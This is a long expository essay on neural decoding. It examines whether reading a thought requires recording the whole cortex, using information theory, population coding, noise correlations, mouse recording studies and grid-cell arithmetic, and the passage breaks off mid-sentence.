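# How much neural context is needed to decode a single neural pattern

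## The claim, and what it means for a pattern to need context

Neural decoding means inferring what a person or animal perceives, does or thinks from a recording of brain activity. Researchers have used recordings from single cells, electrode grids and brain scanners to decode targets ranging from the direction of an arm movement to spoken words. All of these recordings leave out most of what the brain is doing. Some capture a few hundred cells out of billions, while others cover the whole brain but blur huge numbers of cells into each value.

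The whole-cortex claim is a strong view about context. It holds that a pattern of brain activity in one place has meaning only together with the patterns that feed it and those active beside it. Reading a thought would therefore require recording the entire cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain on which perception, language and planning largely depend. The claim is partly right, but "context" covers several different things, and a decoder (the procedure that interprets the activity) needs much more of some than of others.

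### What a recording picks up

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, receive signals on branching fibres called dendrites. When enough signals arrive close together, the neuron sends a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, down its output fibre, the axon. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, but their number and timing vary. Neuroscientists call the code a rate code if only the number of spikes matters, and a temporal code if their order matters too. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code* gives an example of two spike sequences that would have different meanings because their order differs. The article puts the average firing rate of neurons in prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, at only one or two spikes a second, so half a second of recording from one of these neurons will often contain no spikes.

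The human cortex is about 2.5 millimetres thick and has six layers. Neuroscientists divide it into areas, including some that are mainly visual, some that are auditory and some concerned with movement. They arrange many of these areas in rough hierarchies. In vision, early areas respond to edges at particular places, and later areas respond to shapes, faces and objects. Connections run from early areas to later ones and back.

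Counts of cell nuclei put the human cortex at about 16 billion neurons. Against that number the usual instruments look like this:

| Instrument | What it registers | Neurons in one reading | Share of the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine electrode | Spikes of the nearest cells | One to a few | One in several billion |
| Array of about 100 electrodes | Spikes at points spread over a few millimetres | Roughly 100 | 1 in 160 million |
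| Many-channel probe | Spikes along a line through the tissue | Several hundred | About 1 in 30 million |
| One fMRI voxel | Blood oxygen, with a lag of seconds | Up to a million, merged into one number | 1 in 16,000 |

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into voxels, cubes one to three millimetres across. Electrodes on the brain's surface record the summed voltage of many thousands of cells, without separating their spikes.

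A single fMRI scan covers the whole cortex, so in one sense researchers have been recording all of it for decades, but so coarsely that two quite different arrangements of spikes inside a voxel can produce the same value. The claim that reading a thought takes the whole cortex must therefore specify whether it means every region or every cell. Anatomy does not settle in advance how much is enough. In *Coding in Large-Scale Cortical Populations*, MacLean and Hatsopoulos describe simultaneous recording from hundreds of neurons as increasingly routine, but they write that although a given piece of information is carried by more than one neuron, it is still unclear how many are involved and how wide a stretch of cortex they span.

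### Encoding and decoding

Researchers can study such recordings in two directions. An encoding model predicts neural activity from events in the world, such as how many spikes a neuron will fire when a monkey sees a vertical bar. A decoder uses the spikes to infer what happened in the world, such as whether the bar was vertical. MacLean and Hatsopoulos point out that a complete theory of encoding has to explain how cells and synapses produce the code, what the code represents, and what purpose it serves, whereas someone who builds a decoder can treat the mechanism and purpose as a black box and establish only what the activity represents.

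Much of the appeal of the whole-cortex claim seems to come from questions about encoding. Explaining why a neuron fired means tracing its inputs, then the inputs to those inputs, with no obvious place to stop. Decoding a pattern does not require that explanation.

A decoder requires different contents to leave different patterns. The Conversation's *Can AI read our minds?* states the usual assumption that each conscious mental state has a neural correlate, a particular pattern of neurons firing. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle how much cortex the pattern covers. Two contents may share the same pattern within a smaller region, and then no procedure can distinguish them using that region alone. Decoding is still possible when one content has several patterns. Ten different patterns may all go with seeing a dog, as long as none of them also occurs with seeing a cat.

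A decoder can read something from neural activity without being perfect. The philosophical paper *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* proposes necessary and sufficient conditions for mind reading, and a metric for comparing one episode of it with another. Treating mind reading as a matter of degree fits the evidence better than a yes or no, since a decoder that picks the right word from a set of fifty 90% of the time has clearly extracted a lot from the activity but also missed something.

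### The argument for the whole cortex

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A local pattern (the activity of the limited set of cells, electrodes or voxels that a decoder receives) fits several contents when taken alone.
2. Activity elsewhere in the cortex settles which of them is present.
3. That other activity is itself a pattern that fits several contents, so it needs further activity to settle it, and so on.
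4. The settling ends only with the whole cortex in view.

The argument comes easily to anyone who thinks of the cortex as a hierarchy in which small patterns make up larger ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave that idea its best-known popular form in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). His "pattern recognition theory of mind" holds that one mechanism for recognizing, remembering and predicting patterns, repeated hundreds of millions of times, accounts for the variety of human thought. Laub (2012), in *Book Review*, quotes Kurzweil's figures of half a million cortical columns with 60,000 neurons each, or 30 billion neurons. At roughly a hundred neurons per recognizer, that makes 300 million recognizers. The 30 billion figure is nearly twice the number of neurons estimated by counting cell nuclei.

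*Kurzweil's Pattern-Recognition Theory of Mind* (Wadhawan, 2014) retells the example of the printed word APPLE to show how a pattern recognizer works. The recognizer for APPLE takes inputs from the recognizers for its letters. Its single output is its axon, which Kurzweil calls the pattern's name, and when the axon fires, the brain has recognized APPLE. The word is also part of higher-level patterns, just as the letter A is part of every word that contains it. One A recognizer connects to all of those words, so the brain does not store a separate description of A for each.

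Signals also travel downward. Once A, P, P and L have come in, the APPLE recognizer sends a signal that lowers the E recognizer's threshold, so that even a smudged or incomplete E makes it fire. In a passage quoted by Wadhawan (2014), Kurzweil adds inhibitory signals from below and above, which make a recognizer less likely to fire when lower patterns or the wider situation are inconsistent with its pattern. Each recognizer combines these signals with stored values for the importance and expected size of each input to calculate the probability that its pattern is present. Kurzweil (2013), in *How to Make a Mind*, describes the resulting knowledge as "deeply nested patterns of patterns". Du Castel (2015), in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, extended the scheme from sensing to movement.

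Kurzweil comes close to the four-step argument in a passage that Laub quotes from page 55 of the book. He writes that each pattern in the neocortex (the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex) is "meaningful only in light of the information carried in the levels below it", and adds that other patterns at the same and higher levels also affect its interpretation by providing context. This amounts to the first two steps, and a hierarchy with many levels suggests the third. But Kurzweil does not conclude that interpreting a pattern takes the whole cortex, either in this passage or in the book's introduction or the magazine excerpt. A reader might infer that from what he writes, but it should not be attributed to him.

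Taken literally, his theory even implies that some patterns can be decoded without neural context. If the APPLE axon fires when and only when the brain has recognized the word, then someone who knows which axon it is can read the word from that axon alone, without recording the other 299,999,999 recognizers. The A axon would not be enough to identify the word, since it fires for a great many words. Whether a single output is enough therefore depends on which recognizer the electrode is recording.

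Kurzweil argues from anatomy and from thought experiments, such as the difficulty of reciting the alphabet backwards, and none of this is experimental evidence about decoding. Wadhawan thinks the model is "bound to be correct", partly because of the success of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, but winning a quiz shows very little about how cortex is wired. Laub, who admires the book, suspects that the model is too simple and notes how closely it follows an earlier theory by Jeff Hawkins. Kurzweil's recognizers also interweave and have no physical boundaries, so nobody could locate one in a slice of tissue and put an electrode in it. The theory is useful here as a clear picture of why context might matter.

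### What people mean by context

Four different things could help a decoder that receives the activity of a few cells while a person reads a word, and all four are called context.

One kind of context is *activity context*, meaning activity outside the local pattern at about the same time. It includes activity in the earlier stages that feed the local pattern, such as in cells that respond to single letters, and activity in neighbouring cells and other areas, including higher ones. Recording it requires more electrodes or a wider scan.

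*Temporal context* is the activity that came before the pattern. If the cells respond to letters one at a time, then A, P, P and L make E a good guess for what follows. A longer recording of the same cells provides this context, so the decoder doesn't need recordings from more of the cortex.

The decoder also uses a *codebook*, the learned mapping from patterns to contents for one particular brain. A cell's content can't be read off the cell itself, and the cell that goes with APPLE in one brain has no exact counterpart in another. Researchers usually build the codebook by presenting known words and recording the brain's response. This can take hours, but it happens before decoding starts, and the decoder then stores the result.

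The last is the *prior*, the probability the decoder assigns to each possible content before it receives any neural activity. It can come from the experimenter's list of possible words or from a language model, and none of it has to come from the brain under study.

Bayes' rule shows where the codebook and the prior enter. Write x for a content and r for a local pattern. Then

p(x | r) = p(r | x) p(x) / p(r)

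The left side is the probability of the content given the pattern, which is what the decoder computes. The term p(r | x), the probability of the pattern when that content is present, is the codebook. The term p(x) is the prior. Adding activity context c means replacing r with the pair (r, c) throughout, so the decoder needs a larger codebook as well as a larger recording.

Steven Pinker's essay *Will the mind figure out how the brain works?* opens with a person staring at a flickering screen in which scientists have hidden one of two patterns. The scientists watch one cell among billions. When it fires, the person sees one pattern, and when it stops, the person sees the other. This is a counterexample to the whole-cortex claim, but a limited one, because it relies heavily on the scientists' prior knowledge that there are only two possibilities. They need only one bit, the information in a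 fair yes or no, and a cell that is either firing or silent can supply it. If they had hidden one of a million pictures, they would have needed about 20 bits, and the same cell would have supplied at most one.

The whole-cortex claim is about activity context. If a decoder fails without its language model, that is evidence about the prior, and recording more cortex might not have helped. Kurzweil's remark about the levels below can be read similarly. Finding out that a certain axon corresponds to APPLE may well require knowing what feeds it. But that knowledge would be needed only once, to build the codebook, and it would not follow that the letter cells must be recorded every time the person reads the word.

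### How much context adds, in bits

Information theory gives the question a number. Let X be the content, R the local pattern and C the activity context. The entropy of X,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

is the average uncertainty about the content in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely contents and 3 bits for eight. H(X|R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the decoder has seen R. The local pattern therefore supplies

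I(X;R) = H(X) − H(X|R)

and the context supplies, on top of that,

I(X;C|R) = H(X|R) − H(X|R,C)

This last quantity is the *conditional information*, the amount the context adds about the content once the local pattern is known. That condition makes it stricter than asking whether the context is related to the content at all.

Two cells, A and B, are enough to show how different those questions are. Each cell is either active or silent. A is the local pattern, and B is its context.

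Suppose first that the content is a yes or no, each equally likely, that A is active exactly when the answer is yes, and that B copies A. Someone who recorded only B could read the answer perfectly, but once A is recorded, B adds 0 bits, because A already determines the answer. So finding that a distant area "also carries information" about a content is not evidence that a decoder needs that area.

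Now suppose that A and B are each active half the time, independently, and that the content is whether they agree. Knowing the state of one cell leaves the other equally likely to be active or silent, so the chance that they agree is still one half. Either cell alone therefore gives 0 bits about the content, and adding the other as context gives the full 1 bit. An experimenter who tested the cells one by one would have discarded both as uninformative.

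Most real cases probably lie between these. For example, if A and B each give the right answer 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, either one alone supplies 0.53 bits and the other adds 0.21.

| Case | A alone | B alone | What B adds to A | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent readings, each 90% right | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Content is whether A and B agree | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

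The agreement case does some damage to the four-step argument. Cell A fits both contents, and so does cell B, which is supposed to settle the matter. By the reasoning of the third step B should now need a third cell to settle it. It needs none. Two patterns that are each hopelessly ambiguous can fix the content between them, so the ambiguity of the context is no proof that more context is necessary. MacLean and Hatsopoulos use written numbers to make a related point about groups of neurons: "1" and "2" each have a meaning, and "12" refers to something quite different from either. Reading it takes both digits, and does not take all the other figures on the page. (One does have to know that no third digit stands in front. A decoder faces the same problem when it has to know which cells belong together.)

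Context can add at most H(X|R), the uncertainty that remains once the local pattern is known. If a person is saying one of fifty equally likely words, identifying the word takes about 5.6 bits of information. If the local pattern supplies 4 of them, the rest of the cortex can add at most 1.6. When regions are added one after another, their combined gain has the same limit. The limit does not determine where the missing 1.6 bits are, and they might be in a single cell next to the electrode or spread in tiny amounts over every area.

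It is even possible to design a cortex for which the whole-cortex claim would be true. Extend the agreement case to n cells and let the content be whether the number of active cells is odd or even. Then any n − 1 of the cells give 0 bits, and only the full set gives the answer. Such a code would be a terrible one for a brain, though. If each cell is wrong with probability e, independently, the result comes out right with probability

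(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

For 100 cells that are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, this is 57 per cent, barely better than chance. MacLean and Hatsopoulos stress that single cortical neurons vary a great deal from trial to trial, even under well-controlled conditions. A brain made of such cells would benefit from spreading information redundantly, so it plausibly does. This argument does not rule out agreement codes among small groups of cells.

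Measuring conditional information in a real brain is hard because the number of possible joint patterns doubles with each two-state cell, so twenty cells have about a million. Experimenters mostly compare a decoder's accuracy with and without the extra activity. If accuracy rises on fresh data, the context added information. If it stays flat, that result alone does not show whether the context had nothing to add or the decoder had too little data to learn how to use it.

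### Causes that a decoder need not observe

Every spike in the cortex has causes elsewhere. According to MacLean and Hatsopoulos, only about 5 per cent of the connections onto a neuron in the primary sensory areas come from ascending inputs, which bring signals up from the senses. A similar share comes from distant parts of the cortex, and connections are most likely between neighbours. These are counts of connections, and a small number of connections may still have a large effect. A neuron's firing therefore depends on a lot of activity that no nearby electrode will record, and the whole-cortex claim is correct on this point.

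A decoder may not need to take a pattern's context as input, even if that context produced the pattern, because the effects of the context may already be in the pattern. Similarly, a thermometer on a wall responds to the boiler, the open window and the sun, but someone who wants to know the temperature only has to read the thermometer.

For context beneath the local pattern the point has an exact form. Suppose the content affects the earlier stage C, and C alone passes the effect on to R. Then

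I(X;C|R) = I(X;C) − I(X;R)

The earlier stage, C, adds only the information about the content that the local pattern, R, has lost. If R has kept all of that information, C adds nothing, even though C is the whole cause of R. If R has kept only a coarse version, a second electrode at the earlier stage could recover the missing detail.

What counts as lost depends on what one wants to decode. In the smudged E example, the E recognizer might fire because the APPLE recognizer has lowered its threshold. Its output is enough to tell which letter the reader takes the mark to be, because it already reflects the reader's expectation. But the same output could occur whether the page showed a clear E or the reader mostly expected one. To distinguish these cases, the decoder would have to look at the stages beneath, which carry the evidence from the page, or at the signal from above.

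A pattern is harder to decode when context changes what it stands for and nothing in the pattern shows the change. In the agreement example, whether an active A means yes or no depends entirely on B, and nothing about A shows which. Kurzweil's downward signals have a milder effect. They make the E recognizer more or less ready to fire, but it still stands for E, so a codebook made on one occasion would still work on the next. Only recordings can show whether real neurons also keep their meanings when circumstances change.

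## How many neurons settle what one neuron leaves open

Many neurons in motor cortex, the strip of cortex that sends movement commands towards the spinal cord, fire fastest when the arm moves in one direction and more slowly the further the movement turns away from it. This dependence of a neuron's average response on a stimulus or movement is its *tuning*. For these cells a cosine describes it fairly well:

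f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the direction of movement, θ₀ the cell's preferred direction, b its baseline rate and k the depth of the tuning. A cell that prefers 90 degrees, with b = 20 and k = 10 spikes a second, fires at 25 spikes a second for movements at both 30 and 150 degrees, because both lie 60 degrees from its preferred direction. Even a perfect measurement of the rate would leave two possible directions.

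The measurement is also noisy. At 25 spikes a second, a neuron fires an average of 12 or 13 spikes in half a second. If the variance of the count equals its mean, a common approximation for cortical cells, the standard deviation is about 3.5 spikes. A count of 9 would then be unremarkable, even though 9 is the average for a movement about 100 degrees away from the preferred direction.

A second cell resolves the ambiguity between the two directions. If it prefers 0 degrees and otherwise matches the first, it fires at 28.7 spikes a second for the movement at 30 degrees and at 11.3 for the one at 150. A rate of 28.7 from the second cell alone would also fit a movement at −30 degrees, but only 30 degrees fits the rates of both cells. Dealing with noise takes more cells. Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found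 that stimuli at the threshold of what mice can perceive evoke such sparse and unreliable activity in the primary visual cortex that their orientation could not be reliably read from any individual neuron. Performance improved quickly when neurons were combined.

### From single neurons to the population vector

Horace Barlow's 1972 "neuron doctrine" gave individual cells a much larger role. He proposed that a percept corresponds to activity in a small number of highly selective neurons, while most others stay silent. On this view, ambiguous cells are mainly in the early stages of processing, and an electrode at a late enough stage would find cells that can be decoded with little information from other neurons. Kurzweil's APPLE axon is an extreme case of the same idea.

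Georgopoulos and colleagues went the other way in 1986, with broadly tuned motor cells and a rule for adding them up. Each cell contributes an arrow in its preferred direction, and its firing rate sets the length of the arrow. Measured from baseline, the *population vector* is

P = Σᵢ (rᵢ − bᵢ) cᵢ

where rᵢ is the rate of cell i and cᵢ an arrow of length one in its preferred direction. In the example above, the first cell contributes 5 units towards 90 degrees and the second 8.7 units towards 0 degrees. The sum points at 30 degrees, which is the movement. With many cells whose preferred directions spread evenly around the circle, the noise in the separate arrows largely averages out.

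The population vector is simple to compute but often uses neural data inefficiently. If more cells prefer one direction than the others, the sum is biased toward that direction. MacLean and Hatsopoulos note that the population vector does not always give the least variable estimate and can decode poorly, while other methods, such as the optimal linear estimator, are optimal under certain assumptions. A variant of that estimator let a paralysed patient control a robotic arm in ten dimensions in real time.

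They also point out that researchers first applied the population vector to neurons recorded one after another. Combining such recordings means assuming that each cell's chance fluctuations are independent of every other cell's. If the fluctuations were independent, the variance of an average over N cells would fall as 1/N, and a large enough pool could reach any precision.

### When the noise is shared

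*Neural population coding*, a review of the field, distinguishes two kinds of correlation between cells. Signal correlation is the similarity of two cells' average responses across stimuli. Noise correlation is the tendency of their responses to vary together from trial to trial while the stimulus stays the same, and measuring it requires recording both cells simultaneously.

In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) asked why single neurons often match the sensitivity of a trained observer, who has a great many neurons to pool. They recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously over repeated presentations of a stimulus. The correlation in spike count averaged only 0.12, but their theoretical analysis showed that even a correlation this weak can severely limit what a pool can signal.

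Fisher information makes the effect easy to calculate. In its linear form it is

J = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

where f′ lists how steeply each cell's average response changes with the stimulus, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the noise. A larger J means finer discrimination, and 1/√J is the smallest typical error that an unbiased linear decoder can achieve near the stimulus in question. (This is a different quantity from the mutual information in bits. J concerns small changes around one stimulus, and bits concern the choice among a whole set.)

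Suppose that N cells have the same slope f′ and the same noise variance σ², and that every pair has noise correlation ρ. The best a decoder can do is to average them. The variance of the average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, and dividing the squared slope by it gives

J = (f′²/σ²) × N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The first factor is what a single cell supplies, so the second is the number of independent cells that the pool is worth.

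| Cells in the pool | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Without limit | Without limit | 10 |

If the noise in each pair of cells has correlation ρ, a pool of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent cells. At the 0.12 that Zohary and colleagues measured, that limit is 8.3 cells, so even an endless pool would cut the typical error of a single cell by a factor of only 2.9. If cortex worked like this, a decoder would gain almost nothing after the first hundred or so cells.

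### Which correlations impose a ceiling

The ceiling of 10 assumes that all the cells are identical, which isn't true of real populations. Two cells might have opposite slopes, so that a small clockwise tilt of a visual pattern makes one fire more and the other less. A chance rise in excitability would make both fire more. Averaging the two responses would lose the signal, but subtracting one from the other keeps it and cancels the shared rise.

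The gain doesn't even require opposite slopes. Keep the uniform correlation ρ, but let the slopes vary across cells with mean m and variance v. The formula becomes

J = (N/σ²) × [ v/(1 − ρ) + m²/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ]

The first term grows in proportion to N for any v above zero, while the second has the same ceiling as before. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 10 per cent of their mean, 1,000 cells at ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to 21 independent average cells instead of 9.9, and 10,000 cells are equivalent to 121.

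So which noise can a decoder never remove? Moreno-Bote and colleagues answered this in 2014 with what they called differential correlations. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, give the result in this form. Add to some harmless noise Σ₀ a component that moves all the cells exactly as a small change of the stimulus would:

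Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

If J₀ is the information that the population would have under Σ₀ alone, then

J = J₀ / (1 + εJ₀)

and however large J₀ becomes, J stays below 1/ε. The reason is simple. A random shift of the whole population along f′ looks the same as a real shift of the stimulus, whatever the variety of the cells. If the shared noise is equivalent to a jitter of 0.1 degrees in the angle of a pattern, no linear decoder of these cells will have a typical error below 0.1 degrees.

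*Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* gives the example of two neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area. Both respond to binocular disparity, the small offset between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. Around a disparity of 0.1 degrees, both fire less as the disparity increases. When both fire a little less by chance, their activity matches what a slightly larger disparity would have produced.

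An obvious source of such noise is the sensory input. A small population of sensory cells feeds a much larger one in cortex, and *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that the larger population cannot contain more information than it receives. The pathway carries the input's noise along with the signal and turns both into the same kind of pattern, so recording more of the downstream cells won't remove the error. Recording from an earlier stage might, if the noise entered after that stage. This is one of the clearer cases in which a decoder benefits from context earlier in the pathway.

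The choice of cells matters too, because the cells that are most informative individually need not make the most informative set. *A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* compares two groups of visual neurons. Neurons in one group were individually more informative about large stimuli, but correlations limited that group more as a population. The difference between the groups was only suggestive (P = 0.08).

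Moreno-Bote and colleagues also proposed that only differential correlations can limit information, though according to Moosavi and colleagues their proof covered only certain noise structures. Moosavi and colleagues extend the result to any population sampled from a larger, fixed one. They show that if information keeps rising towards a finite limit as the sample grows, the noise must contain a differential component.

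### Neighbours that carry no signal

The same analysis gives a precise example of context. Suppose a cell has zero slope, so that its average rate stays the same when the stimulus changes slightly. On its own it is useless for detecting the change. But if its noise correlates with the noise of a tuned neighbour, it shows the decoder part of that neighbour's error, and the decoder can subtract it. For two cells of equal variance,

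J = (f′²/σ²) / (1 − ρ²)

Adding the useless cell multiplies the information by more than five when the correlation ρ is 0.9, and increases it by only 1 per cent when ρ is 0.1. More such cells help further, but if every pair has the same correlation, even an unlimited number can multiply the tuned cell's information by at most 1/(1 − ρ), an increase of 11 per cent at ρ = 0.1. Cells beside the local pattern can therefore matter even when they seem unrelated to the content, though in this simple model they help only modestly at correlations of the usual size.

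Conversely, Moosavi and colleagues show that a second cell may respond clearly to the stimulus and still add no information. This happens when its response changes by exactly the amount that its correlation with the first cell would predict.

### What large recordings show

Measurements in mice have extended the argument from pairs of cells to tens of thousands. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) used a microscope to record up to 50,000 neurons simultaneously, and typically about 20,000, while mice viewed gratings, patterns of parallel stripes. They used linear regression to find a weight for each cell, combined the cells into what they called "super-neurons", and tested these on trials not used in the fitting.

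The discrimination threshold, the difference in angle at which the decoder chose correctly three times out of four, was 0.35 degrees in the primary visual cortex (V1) and 0.37 degrees in higher visual areas. The super-neurons distinguished 45 degrees from 46 on 95 per cent of test trials. Mice in behavioural experiments needed a difference of about 29 degrees. A sample from one visual area therefore contained far more information about a grating's angle than the mice's behaviour showed, and Stringer and colleagues conclude that how later stages use V1's activity limits the mouse's perception.

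Researchers still dispute whether the precision has a ceiling. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, reported signatures of information-limiting correlations. Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed part of the Stringer data, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from each of five mice, gratings between 43 and 47 degrees, and about 1,000 trials per degree. They split the noise into independent directions and measured how strong each was and how closely it aligned with the signal. The noise in some strong directions grows with the population and overlaps with the signal, but in their fits the overlap is too small to stop the information from growing.

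For one of the mice, they estimate that J grows roughly as N to the power 0.52, so four times as many cells would about double the information and cut the typical error by 30 per cent. They also show that a saturating curve can fit a finite recording well even when the underlying information has no limit. The objection seems right, but their own conclusion is also an extrapolation, and the retina supplies a limited amount of information in any case. The two positions don't differ much for someone building a decoder, because each added cell contributes less under both.

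Most decoding tasks are much coarser than telling 45 degrees from 46. In *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimated how many cells it takes to identify one of 32 equally likely stimuli, which requires 5 bits of information. That many cells have too many joint response patterns to count directly, so the researchers estimated each cell's chance of being active for each stimulus and assumed that, for a given stimulus, the cells fire independently. They then simulated responses from this model, computed how strongly each response pointed to the stimulus that produced it rather than the others, and averaged the results.

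| Recording in the mouse | Cells available | Cells that halve the uncertainty | Cells that come within 1% of 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, gratings | 8,991 | 63 | 613 |
| V1, natural images | 11,523 | 71 | 513 |
| Hippocampus, position on a circular track | 1,485 | 174 | Not reached with all 1,485 |

The samples were random, so nobody had to find the best cells first. In each recording, the remaining uncertainty fell roughly exponentially, with each further batch of cells removing about the same share of what was left. Cells that responded significantly to the stimuli reduced uncertainty more than twice as fast as the others. For the gratings, 613 cells are about 7 per cent of the recording, and the rest could add at most 0.05 bits about which of the 32 gratings was on the screen. Those other cells may still carry plenty of information about finer differences in angle.

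The assumption of independence is the main weakness of these estimates. The model reproduced the correlations between cells well for gratings, less well for natural images and only partly in the hippocampus, and it missed strong correlations in a smaller recording from a salamander's retina. If cells share errors, the number of neurons needed could be higher. The numbers are best treated as estimates for a simplified population with realistic tuning, and they show that a few hundred ordinary cells can in principle identify one of 32 things.

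*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence that is easy to mistake for the same result. It examines scores that researchers use to compare neural populations. One of these, representational similarity analysis, measures how different a population's responses are for every pair of stimuli, then compares the resulting table of differences with another population's table. In recordings from mouse retina and V1, subsets of about 5 per cent of the neurons scored close to the maximum when compared with the full population. On two of the standard scores, even randomly chosen subsets did so.

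The other 95 per cent of neurons may still matter for decoding. Bertram and colleagues compared subsets that spread across all the kinds of response in a population with subsets that contained only a few clusters of similar cells. The similarity scores were nearly the same, but a simple classifier could be much less accurate with the clustered subsets. In one set of V1 recordings with gratings, its accuracy was 0.80 with the spread-out subset and 0.20 with the clustered one. A subset can therefore have a high similarity score even if it lacks cells that a decoder needs, and the score doesn't show how the population is organised internally.

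All these counts concern a single moment. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) argue from a theoretical model that a few thousand neurons may be enough for near-optimal decoding of an instantaneous pattern, whereas predicting how the activity will develop over several seconds may take millions. The figure of millions comes from simulated networks and is much less certain than the mouse measurements. But people who say that understanding a piece of cortex requires recording nearly all of it may be thinking of predicting its activity over time.

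### Whether a decoder must use the correlations

A decoder that ignores noise correlations replaces the probability of the whole pattern with a product over single cells:

p(r | x) ≈ p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x) × … × p(r_N | x)

A decoder that ignores correlations between cells receives the same recording as one that uses them. Using the correlations requires a codebook that includes how the cells vary together as well as how each responds. Learning this takes simultaneous recordings and a lot of data, because 100 cells have 4,950 pairs and 20,000 cells have about 200 million.

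Ignoring correlations doesn't always make the estimate worse. For the pool of identical cells, the best weights are equal with or without correlations, so a decoder that ignores correlations gives the same estimate as one that accounts for them. It only overstates the precision of that estimate, by a factor of 3.3 for 100 cells at ρ = 0.1. But such a decoder gives the untuned neighbour no weight, so it loses all the improvement that cell could provide.

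Researchers have studied the question most closely in the retina, whose output cells, the ganglion cells, lie in a thin sheet that electrodes can cover densely. In *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population*, Marre, Botella-Soler and colleagues (2015) used a linear decoder to reconstruct the position of a moving bar very precisely from the activity of more than 100 ganglion cells. Accuracy levelled off as they added cells, which means that much of the information from the later cells was redundant.

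In an influential early study, Nirenberg and colleagues (2001) found that taking the correlations between ganglion cells into account added very little information, and they argued that the cells act as independent encoders. *Rank Order Coding* contrasts this argument with the view that the relative activity of cells carries information of its own, and reports a considerable amount of such joint information in pairs of cells. This joint information survived when the researchers shuffled the trials, which destroys noise correlations. So a decoder may need to read several cells together even where it can safely ignore their shared noise.

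Pillow and colleagues found a larger effect in 2008. They decoded spikes by inverting a model in which a cell's firing depends on the recent image and on the recent spikes of the cell and its neighbours. This recovered about 20 per cent more information than a version of the model without the links between cells. *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes* reports, using the same kind of model fitted to ganglion cells at different light levels, that decoding can fail when it ignores the correlations. *Fixational Eye Movements Enhance the Precision of Visual Information* reports that correlated firing in the primate retina also contributes to the quality of reconstructed natural images.

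Results from visual cortex are similar at a larger scale. A decoder that treated about 20,000 mouse V1 neurons as independent estimated the angle of gratings, which could have any orientation, with a median error of 2.3 degrees. A linear decoder trained on the whole population, which could weigh the cells against each other, reduced the error to 1.0 degree. When the experimenters split the neurons into two halves and decoded each with the independent method, the two estimates tended to err in the same direction on the same trial. A linear decoder can learn useful weights without an explicit list of 200 million pairwise correlations, so it takes less work in practice than the number of pairs suggests. For many purposes, the independent decoder's error of 2.3 degrees would be small enough.

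### A code that needs several groups at once

In most of these examples, a few cells give a rough answer and extra cells make it more precise. Grid cells work differently. They lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and each one fires at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Cells with the same spacing form a module.

In a simplified version, an animal walks along a track with 105 positions, numbered 0 to 104. The activity of three modules of cells repeats every 3, 5 and 7 positions respectively. Exactly one cell in each module is active at a time, and it gives the remainder when the position is divided by the module's period. If the animal is at position 52, the remainders are 1, 2 and 3.

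The first module alone leaves 35 candidates (1, 4, 7 and so on up to 103). Adding the second reduces them to seven (7, 22, 37, 52, 67, 82 and 97). Of these, only 52 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Since no two of 3, 5 and 7 share a factor and their product is 105, the three remainders always identify exactly one position.

Specifying the position takes log₂ 105 = 6.71 bits. The three modules supply 1.58, 2.32 and 2.81 of these bits without overlap, so each adds as much information when the other two are known as it does alone. A decoder that has only the first module needs the activity context from the other two, however precisely it reads the first module's cells. If the recording of all three is clean, neither a fourth module nor the rest of the cortex could add information about the position on this track.

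Other kinds of context can also replace the missing modules. If other evidence places the animal in the first 15 positions, the modules with periods 3 and 5 are enough. If the decoder located the animal at position 50 a moment ago, and the animal cannot have moved more than three positions since, the module with period 7 is enough by itself, because 52 is the only position in that range with the right remainder.

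Fifteen cells can distinguish as many positions as 105 cells with one position each, but a small error in one module can put the decoded position far from the true one. If the decoder reads the last remainder as 4 instead of 3, it puts the animal at 67. Real grid cells are noisy, fire at the points of a two-dimensional lattice, and have spacings that are not whole numbers, so a brain that relied on the minimum number of modules would often get the position wrong. With more modules, a decoder could detect combinations that match no position on the track. Recording the extra modules would then protect against error, although it adds no new information in the noiseless arithmetic.

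## When the same activity stands for different things

The activity of a single module of grid cells is consistent with many positions, but the module's code is fixed because each cell always corresponds to the same remainder. Decoding is harder when the content that a cell's firing represents changes with circumstances. Cells that change in this way are the best evidence for the first step of the whole-cortex argument, that a local pattern taken alone fits several contents.

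Let c stand for the circumstance, such as the room an animal is in or the task a person is doing. A decoder that doesn't know c has to average over the possibilities:

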